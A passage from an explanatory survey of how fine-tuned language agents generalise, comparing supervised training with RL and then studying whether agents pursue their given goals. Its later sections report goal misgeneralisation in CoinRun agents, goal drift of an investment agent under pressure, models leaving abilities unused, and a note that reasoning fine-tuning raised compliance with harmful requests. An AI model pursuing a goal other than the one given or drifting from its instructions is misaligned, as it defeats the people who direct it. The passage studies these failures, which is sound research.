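The function-choice score measures how much the agent's chosen functions overlap with the correct set, and about half of the gain in this score carried over to unseen tools. The success rate, which GPT-4.1 judged from the final answer, rose by similar amounts on seen and unseen tools. It was higher on unseen tools even before fine-tuning, so the unseen tasks were probably easier.

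These results come from single training runs. Min and colleagues also fine-tuned the component that searches for relevant tool descriptions. On their benchmark, its top five results included 81.5% of the right descriptions, up from 30.0%. Some of the improvement therefore came from better search, which is not evidence that the language model became better at pursuing goals.

Neither the seen nor the unseen tasks isolate an agent's ability to combine familiar tools in new ways. The seen tasks reuse tool sequences from training, and the unseen tasks add new tools. Isolating this ability would require a test like the stitching tests in mazes. Some training sequences would join tool A to tool B, others would join B to C, and the test request would need all three.

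Agents trained on this benchmark also improved on RestBench, which has entirely different functions. Their success rate rose from 1% to 10% on its film tasks, and from 10.5% to 14.0% on its 57 Spotify tasks, a gain of two tasks. Min and colleagues say they designed GOAT mainly to train agents for a known set of tools. Zhang and colleagues would call GOAT a generalisable framework, meaning a method that works in many settings when it has data from each. The success of such a framework doesn't show that its agents are generalisable, meaning that they work in settings for which they have no data.

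### What else can raise a held-out score

Small improvements in format can look like large improvements in goal pursuit. Suppose a model chooses the right command 95% of the time but writes a fifth of its commands in a form the program can't read, and any failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing ten steps is $(0.95\times0.8)^{10}$, or about 6%. If fine-tuning fixes only the format, the chance rises to $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In a fairer baseline, the untuned model would choose from a list of valid commands or be given several examples of the format.

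It is hard to rule out that test tasks leaked into the training data. GPT-4 wrote some of the instructions in AgentTuning, so Zeng and colleagues checked whether any had come from the test sets and found no evidence that they had. This check doesn't cover the pretraining data of GPT-4 or Llama 2, which may have included the held-out benchmarks. Which tasks are held out also differs between systems. BabyAI and ScienceWorld were training environments for AgentGym but not for Agent-FLAN, so each system's average score on held-out tasks would cover different tasks.

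A stronger teacher can pass on knowledge as well as a way of acting, especially when the student imitates its thoughts. Fu and colleagues applied the same method with two teachers, using 4,000 examples from each. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's data gave 11.1% on ScienceWorld, compared with 2.2% for DeepSeek-V2.5's data, although DeepSeek's data gave slightly better results on BabyAI. A stronger teacher can't explain every gain, however. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on data the same model had generated, its success on tasks with one tool rose from 17.1% to 30.9%. These were tools from its training, and its success on tasks with several tools rose only from 13.0% to 14.0%.

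Shared commands can also make a new goal easier than it sounds. An agent that has learned to clean a cup and put it on the desk already has most of the commands for heating a cup and putting it there. It has to replace the sink with the microwave and "clean" with "heat", and the prompt in the study by Ferraz and colleagues lists "heat" among the available commands. Placing two objects mostly repeats the procedure for placing one. Even the task types withheld in that study are therefore similar to the trained ones, and none requires anything as different as leaving the desk empty.

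## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

The fine-tuned agents above often depended on the exact commands in their training data. Many researchers expect RL to avoid this problem, and an influential source of that view is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025).

### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In the card game, the model gets four cards and must write a formula that equals 24, using each card once. In the navigation task, it follows directions along real streets, choosing one move at a time.

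The prompt for each task states a rule, which changes between training and testing. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand includes at least one of them. The navigation agent trains with compass commands such as "north" and must use ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Two more tests change what the model sees. One uses red cards after training on black ones, and the other uses routes in nine cities after training in New York.

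The goal is always to make 24 or finish the route. Only the change of city matches one of the six kinds of unseen goal, because it is a new environment. The navigation rule is closer to the renamed commands in the study by Gu and colleagues.

Both methods started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model after some initial supervised fine-tuning. One copy got more of the same training and the other got RL with PPO:

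| Test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card rule, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card rule, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New navigation commands, text (correct moves) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New navigation commands, images (correct moves) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

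RL improved every score and further supervised training lowered every one, though some of these differences are less clear than others. On the navigation task with images, neither method completed more than 1% of routes with the new commands, since a single wrong move fails the whole route. The test in other cities has only 18 routes, of which the model completed 3 before further training, 2 after supervised training and 14 after RL.

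The starting checkpoint had already had a little supervised training, yet 80.8% of its moves were correct with the new text commands. The model therefore lost the ability to follow a new rule only after much more supervised training.

Chu and colleagues gave both methods the same estimated amount of computation. They estimated that training on a token takes $6N$ operations and generating one takes $2N$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. In the card game, RL generates about six tokens for every token it trains on, so it uses about $6N+12N=18N$ operations per training token, compared with $6N$ for supervised training. With equal computation, the supervised model therefore trains on about three times as many tokens, all from examples that contain the same rule.

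The two methods also learned from different data. Each supervised example paired a prompt with one ideal answer. During RL, a program checked each answer and the model could try again, up to five times per hand. Success under the new card rule rose by only 0.48 percentage points when RL allowed one answer per hand, compared with 5.99 points when it allowed ten. Chu and colleagues also tried supervised training on imperfect attempts that included the program's feedback. The model still got worse under the new rule, but those examples presumably used the training rule too.

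The navigation task has many steps, but it only partly tests how an agent acts on its own outputs. The agent moves to the next location only after choosing the expert's action, and the episode ends if it fails twice, so it never leaves the route or has to find its way back.

### When the rule never changes in training

A model can ignore a rule that never changes in training, just as it can ignore a goal that never changes. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this explains the failures of supervised fine-tuning in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They used the card game, which the model answers in a single reply, and Sokoban, a puzzle that takes many steps. In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

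Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct Sokoban moves, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then told the model to use numbers instead, but scored it with a program that accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. When the program required numbers, the model solved none. It could still solve Sokoban, but it was ignoring the list of commands.

Lin and colleagues then replaced the four command names with random words in each training example and explained the words in the prompt. Separately, they trained the model on written reasoning before each move. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

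| Training | Familiar puzzles | Letters as commands | Mixed symbols as commands | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Moves only, varied command names | 91% | 92% | 84% | 33% |
| Reasoning and moves | 100% | 73% | 22% | 57% |
| Reasoning and moves, varied command names | 100% | 97% | 100% | 58% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 55% | 36% |

Varying the command names almost completely fixed the problem with new commands but didn't help with two-box puzzles, which are the closest thing here to an unseen goal. Training used only one box, so two boxes, like five clean cups, are a new number of a familiar object. Reasoning raised success on the two-box puzzles from 35% to 57%.

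The card game also shows the limits of varied prompts. Training the same model on several card rules raised its success from 23% to 71% when face cards counted as 5. When they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' test, success rose only from 6% to 7%, probably because that test requires arithmetic with larger numbers as well as attention to the rule. Reasoning raised success on that test to 86%, even without varied rules.

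These results show that supervised training can produce a model that follows new rules, but they are weaker evidence that it matches RL. The reasoning in the supervised training data came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks, so the supervised model was imitating solutions that RL had helped to find. Lin and colleagues don't report matching the amount of data or computation across the two methods, and they used the test scores to choose each method's best checkpoint.

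The RL agent may also have been a poor representative of RL. In Sokoban, it earned full reward for a move that matched the recorded expert's and almost nothing for any other move, even one that would have worked just as well. This is much closer to imitation than to rewarding a solved puzzle. With Llama-3.1-8B, the RL agent solved only 43% of familiar puzzles, so beating it on unfamiliar ones is weak evidence against RL.

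### Longer training and better solutions

A supervised model can also look worse than it is because training stopped too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 20,480 maths problems with long written solutions, then tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths but only slightly better at other subjects, and it was worse at following instructions.

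After eight passes, many scores that had fallen at first had recovered to above their starting point. The model's score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction following. Repetition helped more than variety when the number of training steps was fixed. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000.

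Lin and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When they trained models on fixed prompts and short answers, success with new instructions usually rose briefly and then collapsed. The difference in data probably explains the conflicting results. A model can quickly learn short answers to a prompt that never changes, and more training then strengthens its tendency to ignore the prompt. Long solutions take many passes to learn, so a model tested early has copied their length but not their method.

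The science score also depended on the content of the solutions. Training on solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game similar to the card game, raised the score from 44.1% to 53.0%, while training on a set of lower-quality maths solutions lowered it to 38.4%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the useful part of a long solution is its procedure, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. Weaker models gained little from the same data and sometimes got worse. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

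All of these tests use single replies, and Ren and colleagues did not compare the results with RL. Their work therefore makes some reported failures of supervised training less convincing, but does not show that supervised training can match RL.

### Matching the number of attempts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, made that comparison and tried to give supervised training as much data as RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve kinds of task outside maths, again with single replies. RL generated eight attempts per problem, but supervised training would ordinarily use one correct solution. They therefore built four sizes of supervised dataset:

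| What it matched | Approximate number of examples |
|---|---|
| Problems, with one correct solution each | 15,000 |
| Problems that the model solved at least once during RL | 10,000 |
| Correct attempts during RL | 39,000 |
| All attempts during RL, including wrong ones | 138,000 |

RL raised the average score on the twelve tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training did clearly worse than RL when it used one solution per problem. It almost equalled RL when given the same number of correct attempts, and equalled it when given the same total number of attempts, including wrong ones. The last result is surprising because supervised training teaches the model to imitate the wrong solutions too. Hou and colleagues suggest that these solutions still contain useful steps. They also report that a check on the amount of computation supports their conclusion.

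The source of the solutions also varied between Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and the same Qwen2.5-7B after RL. With one solution per problem, solutions from the RL-trained model gave better results outside maths than those from Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 30% from Qwen3-14B did better still. At the largest size, a 90/10 mixture of the two sources beat RL.

So the supervised loss did not prevent the model from generalising. But the model's best training data came mostly from another model that had already been trained with RL. A developer couldn't use this method to avoid RL altogether, although one RL-trained model could supply data for many others.

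Some of RL's original lead may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in which most questions have ten options, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so this model probably failed to write its answers in the format the scoring program required. This test alone contributes 3.7 points to the difference between the two models' twelve-task averages.

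### How far RL carries agents into new environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the tasks are multi-step and the agents act on their own outputs. Xi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with RL in one environment at a time, then tested them in four others without more training. These are two of the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

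| Test environment | Before RL | After RL on ALFWorld | After RL on BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | 28.1 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| WebShop | 28.6 | 34.3 | 10.3 |
| SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | 31.2 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| TextCraft (Minecraft crafting) | 33.6 | 36.1 | 39.3 |

RL on ALFWorld raised the score there by 65.4 points but raised the average in the other four environments by only 3.1. RL on BabyAI lowered the average in the environments other than BabyAI by 3.2 points, mostly because the WebShop score collapsed.

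Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on BabyAI's list of available commands, which the other environments don't provide at each step. This would be a shortcut like the one Lin and colleagues found in supervised models. But relying on the list can't fully explain the results, because the same agent improved slightly on ALFWorld and TextCraft, which also lack it. After RL on BabyAI, the 3-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern. Its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 and its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5.

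Transfer was much better within an environment. Xi and colleagues divided tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the model succeeded before training. After RL on only the easy ALFWorld tasks, the larger model's success rate on the hard ones rose from 21.4% to 89.7%. The hard tasks may involve the same kinds of goal as the easy ones, so this is good evidence of transfer across difficulty but not necessarily to unseen goals.

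The study shows limits of RL but doesn't compare it with supervised fine-tuning, so we don't know how well supervised training in the same five environments would have transferred. Comparing the study's results with the gains in AgentTuning wouldn't show which method transfers better, because AgentTuning used different models, environments and training data.

### What a supervised warm-up protects

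RL in one environment can also reduce an agent's success in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that this usually happened when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL in one environment at a time. They compared two starting points. The first was the model after 20 steps of RL on WebShop, added because the original model almost never succeeded there. The second was the model after a supervised warm-up on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop, including failures. The warm-up included no Sokoban data.

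Both then went through the same RL. These are success rates before and after it:

| RL training | Test | Was the test environment in the warm-up? | No warm-up | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |
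| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |

The warm-up reduced forgetting in the environments it covered but increased forgetting in Sokoban, which it did not cover. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for training with RL on ALFWorld and then testing on WebShop, but the warm-up reduced the performance loss in both.

It's not obvious why the warm-up protected performance on WebShop, since imitating an unfiltered sample of a model's own attempts should, on average, hardly change its choices. Liu and colleagues suggest that exposure to an environment consolidates what the model knows about it. The comparison can't confirm this, because the starting model without the warm-up had also been trained with RL on WebShop.

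More varied observations helped RL much as varied prompts helped supervised training. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the observations in about half of the training attempts. When they trained an agent with RL on Sokoban without the warm-up, these details raised its success on WebShop from 15.0% to 24.8%. This suggests that RL agents can also become too dependent on familiar inputs.

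### Learning to use a failed attempt

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn from earlier attempts at a task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let an agent try the same task up to three times. After a failure, it writes down what went wrong and reads its notes before starting again. Training gives the first attempt credit for later success:

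$$G=g_1+0.6\,g_2+0.36\,g_3$$

Here $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the rewards from the three attempts. If an agent opens every cabinet but runs out of time to wash the cup, ordinary RL gives that attempt no reward. Under this rule, the attempt earns 0.6 if what the agent learned helps it succeed on the second attempt.

Jiang and colleagues compared meta-RL with ordinary RL, using the same number of trajectories per update for both. They report that meta-RL beat ordinary RL by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on the puzzle game MineSweeper and 19 on WebShop. They also found that meta-RL generalised better to harder tasks and to tasks outside the training distribution, in environments including ALFWorld.

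This compares two kinds of RL, so it isn't evidence of how supervised training would do. The agent also restarts from the same situation on each attempt, so extra attempts can reveal where the cup is and make even an unfamiliar goal easier.

### Why RL might have an advantage

Many training methods share a similar loss. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the supervised versions as

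$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\sum_t w_{i,t}\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the response, $\alpha_i$ the weight on the whole response and $w_{i,t}$ the weight on one token. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning sets every weight to 1.

GRPO, an RL algorithm that several of these studies use, samples a group of attempts at the same task. To calculate each attempt's weight, $\alpha_i$, it subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, and success earns 1 and failure 0, each success gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Apart from limiting how much each update can change the model, GRPO differs from ordinary supervised training in where the responses come from and how much weight each one gets.

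Like DAgger, RL trains the model in situations the model itself reaches. DAgger's gains over ordinary fine-tuning suggest that this helps agents. Hou and colleagues found that, for single replies, solutions from an RL-trained version of the model worked better than solutions from a larger model, perhaps because they were closer to what the model would already write.

Negative weights make failed responses less likely, which should help when the records contain many bad choices, as in the example of actions A and B. But Hou and colleagues improved generalisation by training models to imitate wrong solutions, so failures can be useful without a penalty, at least in maths.

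Lin and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which RL left models closer to their starting point than supervised training did. A possible reason is that GRPO gives every attempt a weight of zero when all eight succeed, so the model learns nothing more from that task, while supervised training keeps raising the probability of the recorded answer.

Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by penalising changes to the parameters during supervised training on Sokoban. With the largest penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's success with mixed symbols rose from 0% to 67%, but its success on familiar puzzles fell from 92% to 77%. For Qwen2.5-7B, success with mixed symbols rose to only 23%, and success on puzzles with two boxes fell from 41% to 23%. Limiting these changes seems to preserve some of a model's ability to follow instructions, but it can also prevent the model from learning enough to handle harder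 goals.

Eight attempts at a problem are likely to include methods that one demonstration lacks. Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods in their maths data and found 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other tasks. Varied trajectories might similarly give agents different ways to handle an unfamiliar goal.

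RL doesn't necessarily make an agent's behaviour more varied after training, though. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, an agent trained with one standard RL method solved 48.8% of MineSweeper games on the first try and only 51.6% within three tries. The extra tries rarely helped, probably because the agent kept doing much the same thing.

All four explanations depend at least partly on the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and tries to narrow the gap between supervised fine-tuning and RL by filtering the supervised examples used to train models that handle images.

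### Which comparisons isolate the learning objective

A fair test of the objective would change how the model learns from its data and keep the data the same. The studies differ a lot in how close they come:

| Study | What it keeps equal | What else changes | Multi-step tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Starting checkpoint, estimated computation | Source and number of solutions, feedback, retries | Navigation, but only along the expert's route |
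| Lin and colleagues | Base models, types of task | Source of solutions, training length, prompt variety | Sokoban |
| Ren and colleagues | No RL comparison | Training length, data and model, in separate tests | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Problems, number of attempts | Which model produced the attempts, and when | No |
| Xi and colleagues | No supervised comparison | Training environment | Yes |
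| Liu and colleagues | RL after two starting points | Supervised warm-up or a little RL beforehand | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Base model, trajectories per update | Ordinary or meta-RL | Yes |

Hou and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the training objective, and in their experiment most of RL's advantage disappeared when both methods had the same amount of data. But the RL agent still learned from attempts that changed as it improved, while the supervised model learned from a fixed dataset. The comparison by Chu and colleagues shows that a common form of supervised training can do much worse than a common form of RL, but it doesn't show that the supervised objective is responsible.

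Carta and colleagues matched the number of steps for RL and cloning in a multi-step world, but their results were too uncertain to decide between them. Russo proved that a model that keeps making fresh attempts and imitating its successes is already doing a form of RL, so the objective cannot be fully separated from the data.

There is even less evidence about unseen goals. Most of these tests change a rule, a command, a subject or a whole environment. The exception is the two-box Sokoban puzzles, which demand more than any training puzzle did. Qwen2.5-7B did best on those after supervised training on reasoning, but it had learned by imitating an RL-trained model, and the RL agent it was compared with was rewarded for matching an expert's moves.

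## Whether agents pursue the goal they are given

A success rate doesn't show why an agent failed. Suppose a user asks for a clean cup on the desk and the agent doesn't put one there. The agent may be unable to do the task, perhaps because it can't work out how to wash a cup. It may have the ability but not use it, for instance if it gives up after searching one cabinet but would have searched them all had finding a cup been the whole task. Or it may competently pursue another goal and put a clean cup in the safe every time.

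All three agents score 0 on a benchmark. More practice at washing might help the agent that can't wash a cup, but it would only make the last agent better at filling the safe.

### Ability that goes unused

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses the abilities it has. They test it on the parts of a task separately, predict how well it should do on the whole task, and compare the prediction with the actual result:

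$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{J_{\text{model}}-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{able}}-J_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $J$ is an expected total reward on the whole task. $J_{\text{model}}$ is the model's reward, $J_{\text{random}}$ is the reward of a policy that acts at random, and $J_{\text{able}}$ is the highest reward that any policy with the model's relevant abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

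In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many attempts.
2. Ask it to build the tallest two-block tower, and record the heights of its towers.
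3. Simulate a builder that makes the errors from step 1 and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.
4. Compare the model's towers with the simulated builder's and with randomly chosen pairs.

With four blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 15.9 cm. Its score is (15.9 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measured less accurately, and could be expected to average only 15.9 cm, would score 1 with the same towers.

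Everitt and colleagues used three other tasks. In the first, the model is given the blocks' heights and must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the second, it must also build the towers, while the program replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts with an excerpt from Wikipedia. In the third, it must also measure the blocks first.

Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

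Models can become less accurate in long conversations, which might have explained the shortfall. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the separate parts of the task in one conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so conversation length did not fully explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of the prediction.

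The measure works only if the model understands how the parts fit together, because otherwise poor planning looks like unused ability. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though some tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. A low score can also come from a competing goal. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with taking twenty measurements.

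The researchers left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies. Newer models may behave differently. The results show that models can fail to use an ability they have, but not whether this is more common with unseen goals, because the researchers did not choose tasks that were missing from the models' training.

The same calculation could help with unseen goals. If an agent puts one clean cup on the desk in 95% of attempts, it should manage five in about 77%, provided each cup is an independent task. A success rate of 50% would mean that something besides the difficulty of handling each cup was causing failures, such as drift over a long history or losing count of the cups.

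### Looking for the goal inside the model

Behaviour alone can't always show whether an agent has a mistaken belief or a different goal. An agent that walks past a cup might not want it or might not have noticed it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both a model's actions and its internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text.

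One study tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, on square grids from 7 to 15 cells wide. The model received a text map of the whole grid and moved one cell at a time towards a goal square. It chose optimal moves less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This is evidence that the model wasn't relying on a simple habit such as heading for one corner.

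Other grids contained a key:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, so the key is necessary | 100% | 100% |
| No door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

The model handled the key almost perfectly when it was necessary, but it also tended to move towards keys that were useless. When there was no door, 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, an agent indifferent to the key would pick it up at most about half of the time, but the model did so about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. They also say that the key lowered success on the two-route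 grid, but a difference of four percentage points over about 100 pairs of attempts is too small to establish that.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict something from a model's activations. Given the activations and a cell's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly, and up to 75.7% on grids 11 cells wide, where a linear probe classified only 39.1% correctly. The better probe usually marked several cells around the goal as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position.

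The probe gives a rough map of how the model may have represented the grid. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on this map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. They conclude that many mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That explanation is plausible, but the decoded map did not predict the model's moves better than the real grid did. The moves were optimal 82.5% of the time on the decoded map and about 87% on the real grid. Some wrong moves would also match the decoded map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and more than one can be optimal. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the match above that for the real grid, but it also gave each move more ways to count as optimal.

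Other probes predicted the model's next moves. They predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, they predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. So the activations contained some information about later moves, but far from a complete plan.

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information without showing that the model uses it. The prompt included the goal's position, so finding that position in the activations may only confirm that the model encoded the map. The world-model theorem has a similar limit, since information that an observer can extract from a policy does not necessarily affect the policy's choices.

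A stronger test is to change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes too. Arghal and colleagues tried this by inserting activations from a grid with the agent or goal in another place. Inserting them affected the model's moves only when done at every layer, either at the tokens of the map or at the token just before the move. Changing every layer at the map's tokens is much like giving the model another map. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect, so they did not find a representation of the goal that controls the model's actions.

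### When small RL agents learn a different goal

The clearest examples of agents pursuing a goal other than the intended one come from small neural networks trained with RL in video games. These agents had no language pretraining and no written goal in their input.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies. The only reward came from touching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

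This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit, in a new situation, of a goal other than the intended one. Competence is the difficult part to define, because an agent that bumps into a wall is also not collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

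The left-hand formula gives the probability of the behaviour if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and the right-hand formula gives the probability if it came from a fixed rule $d$ with no goal. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or rule was before the behaviour was observed. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$. The result depends on the weights, so people who disagree about which goals are plausible can't use it to settle the question. Langosco and colleagues computed the two probabilities only in a simple grid world.

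An agent can also reach the intended goal by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent did not seek out the randomly placed coin but still collected it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the small difference could come from the standard agent avoiding lava and monsters more skilfully.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Agents did much better when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them throughout the level during testing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a method for designing training environments automatically, which also helps.

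In these experiments, adding a supervised goal label such as "get the coin" to the input would not have distinguished the coin from the end of the level, because both would still have fitted every training example. A pretrained language model might pursue the coin because it has already learned what "coin" means, but the label alone wouldn't make it do so.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related case in a language model, DeepMind's Gopher. In a test, the model had to evaluate mathematical expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. It asked a redundant question even when the expression had no variables. It had apparently learned to always ask at least one question before answering.

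### Earlier goals that outlast later training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how the order of training affects the goals that small RL agents pursue. The 108 agents moved through mazes towards objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. Some trained on one object and others on two in sequence, with 3 million steps for each object.

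In the test, each maze contained two objects and the agent could go to either. There were 276 pairs, including objects with a new colour or shape, and each agent faced every pair 100 times. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the choice between objects $A$ and $B$ as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If $A$'s score is higher by 1, for example, the agent should choose $A$ 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences where training had given them no reason to prefer either object.

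Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents especially favoured crosses. But in one of the mazes used by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature an agent follows may therefore depend on the particular shapes and colours, and a developer can't assume it will be the one people notice first.

Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second goal had a different colour and shape. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would be expected to value crosses strongly and blackness weakly. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

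Brown and Young also built a model that uses a few numbers to represent how much an agent values each feature, and updates those numbers during simulated training. It predicted the agents' preferences well, including for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to. This suggests that a developer might predict an agent's goals from its training before testing it.

If language models behave similarly, goals from supervised fine-tuning could persist through later RL, or goals from pretraining could persist through both. But these agents learned from images of small mazes, and they had no instructions about which object to pursue in the test. The study is a reason to examine how the order of training stages affects language agents, but it doesn't show what that effect is.

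### Losing the goal during a long task

A language agent may begin with the right goal and later depart from it. Researchers call this goal drift, and it can happen without further training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles in favour of the opposite goal, none of which directly ordered it to change.

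They scored drift by comparing investments with and without this pressure:

$$\mathrm{GD}_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\phi_b-\phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that the agent invested in line with its goal without pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2.

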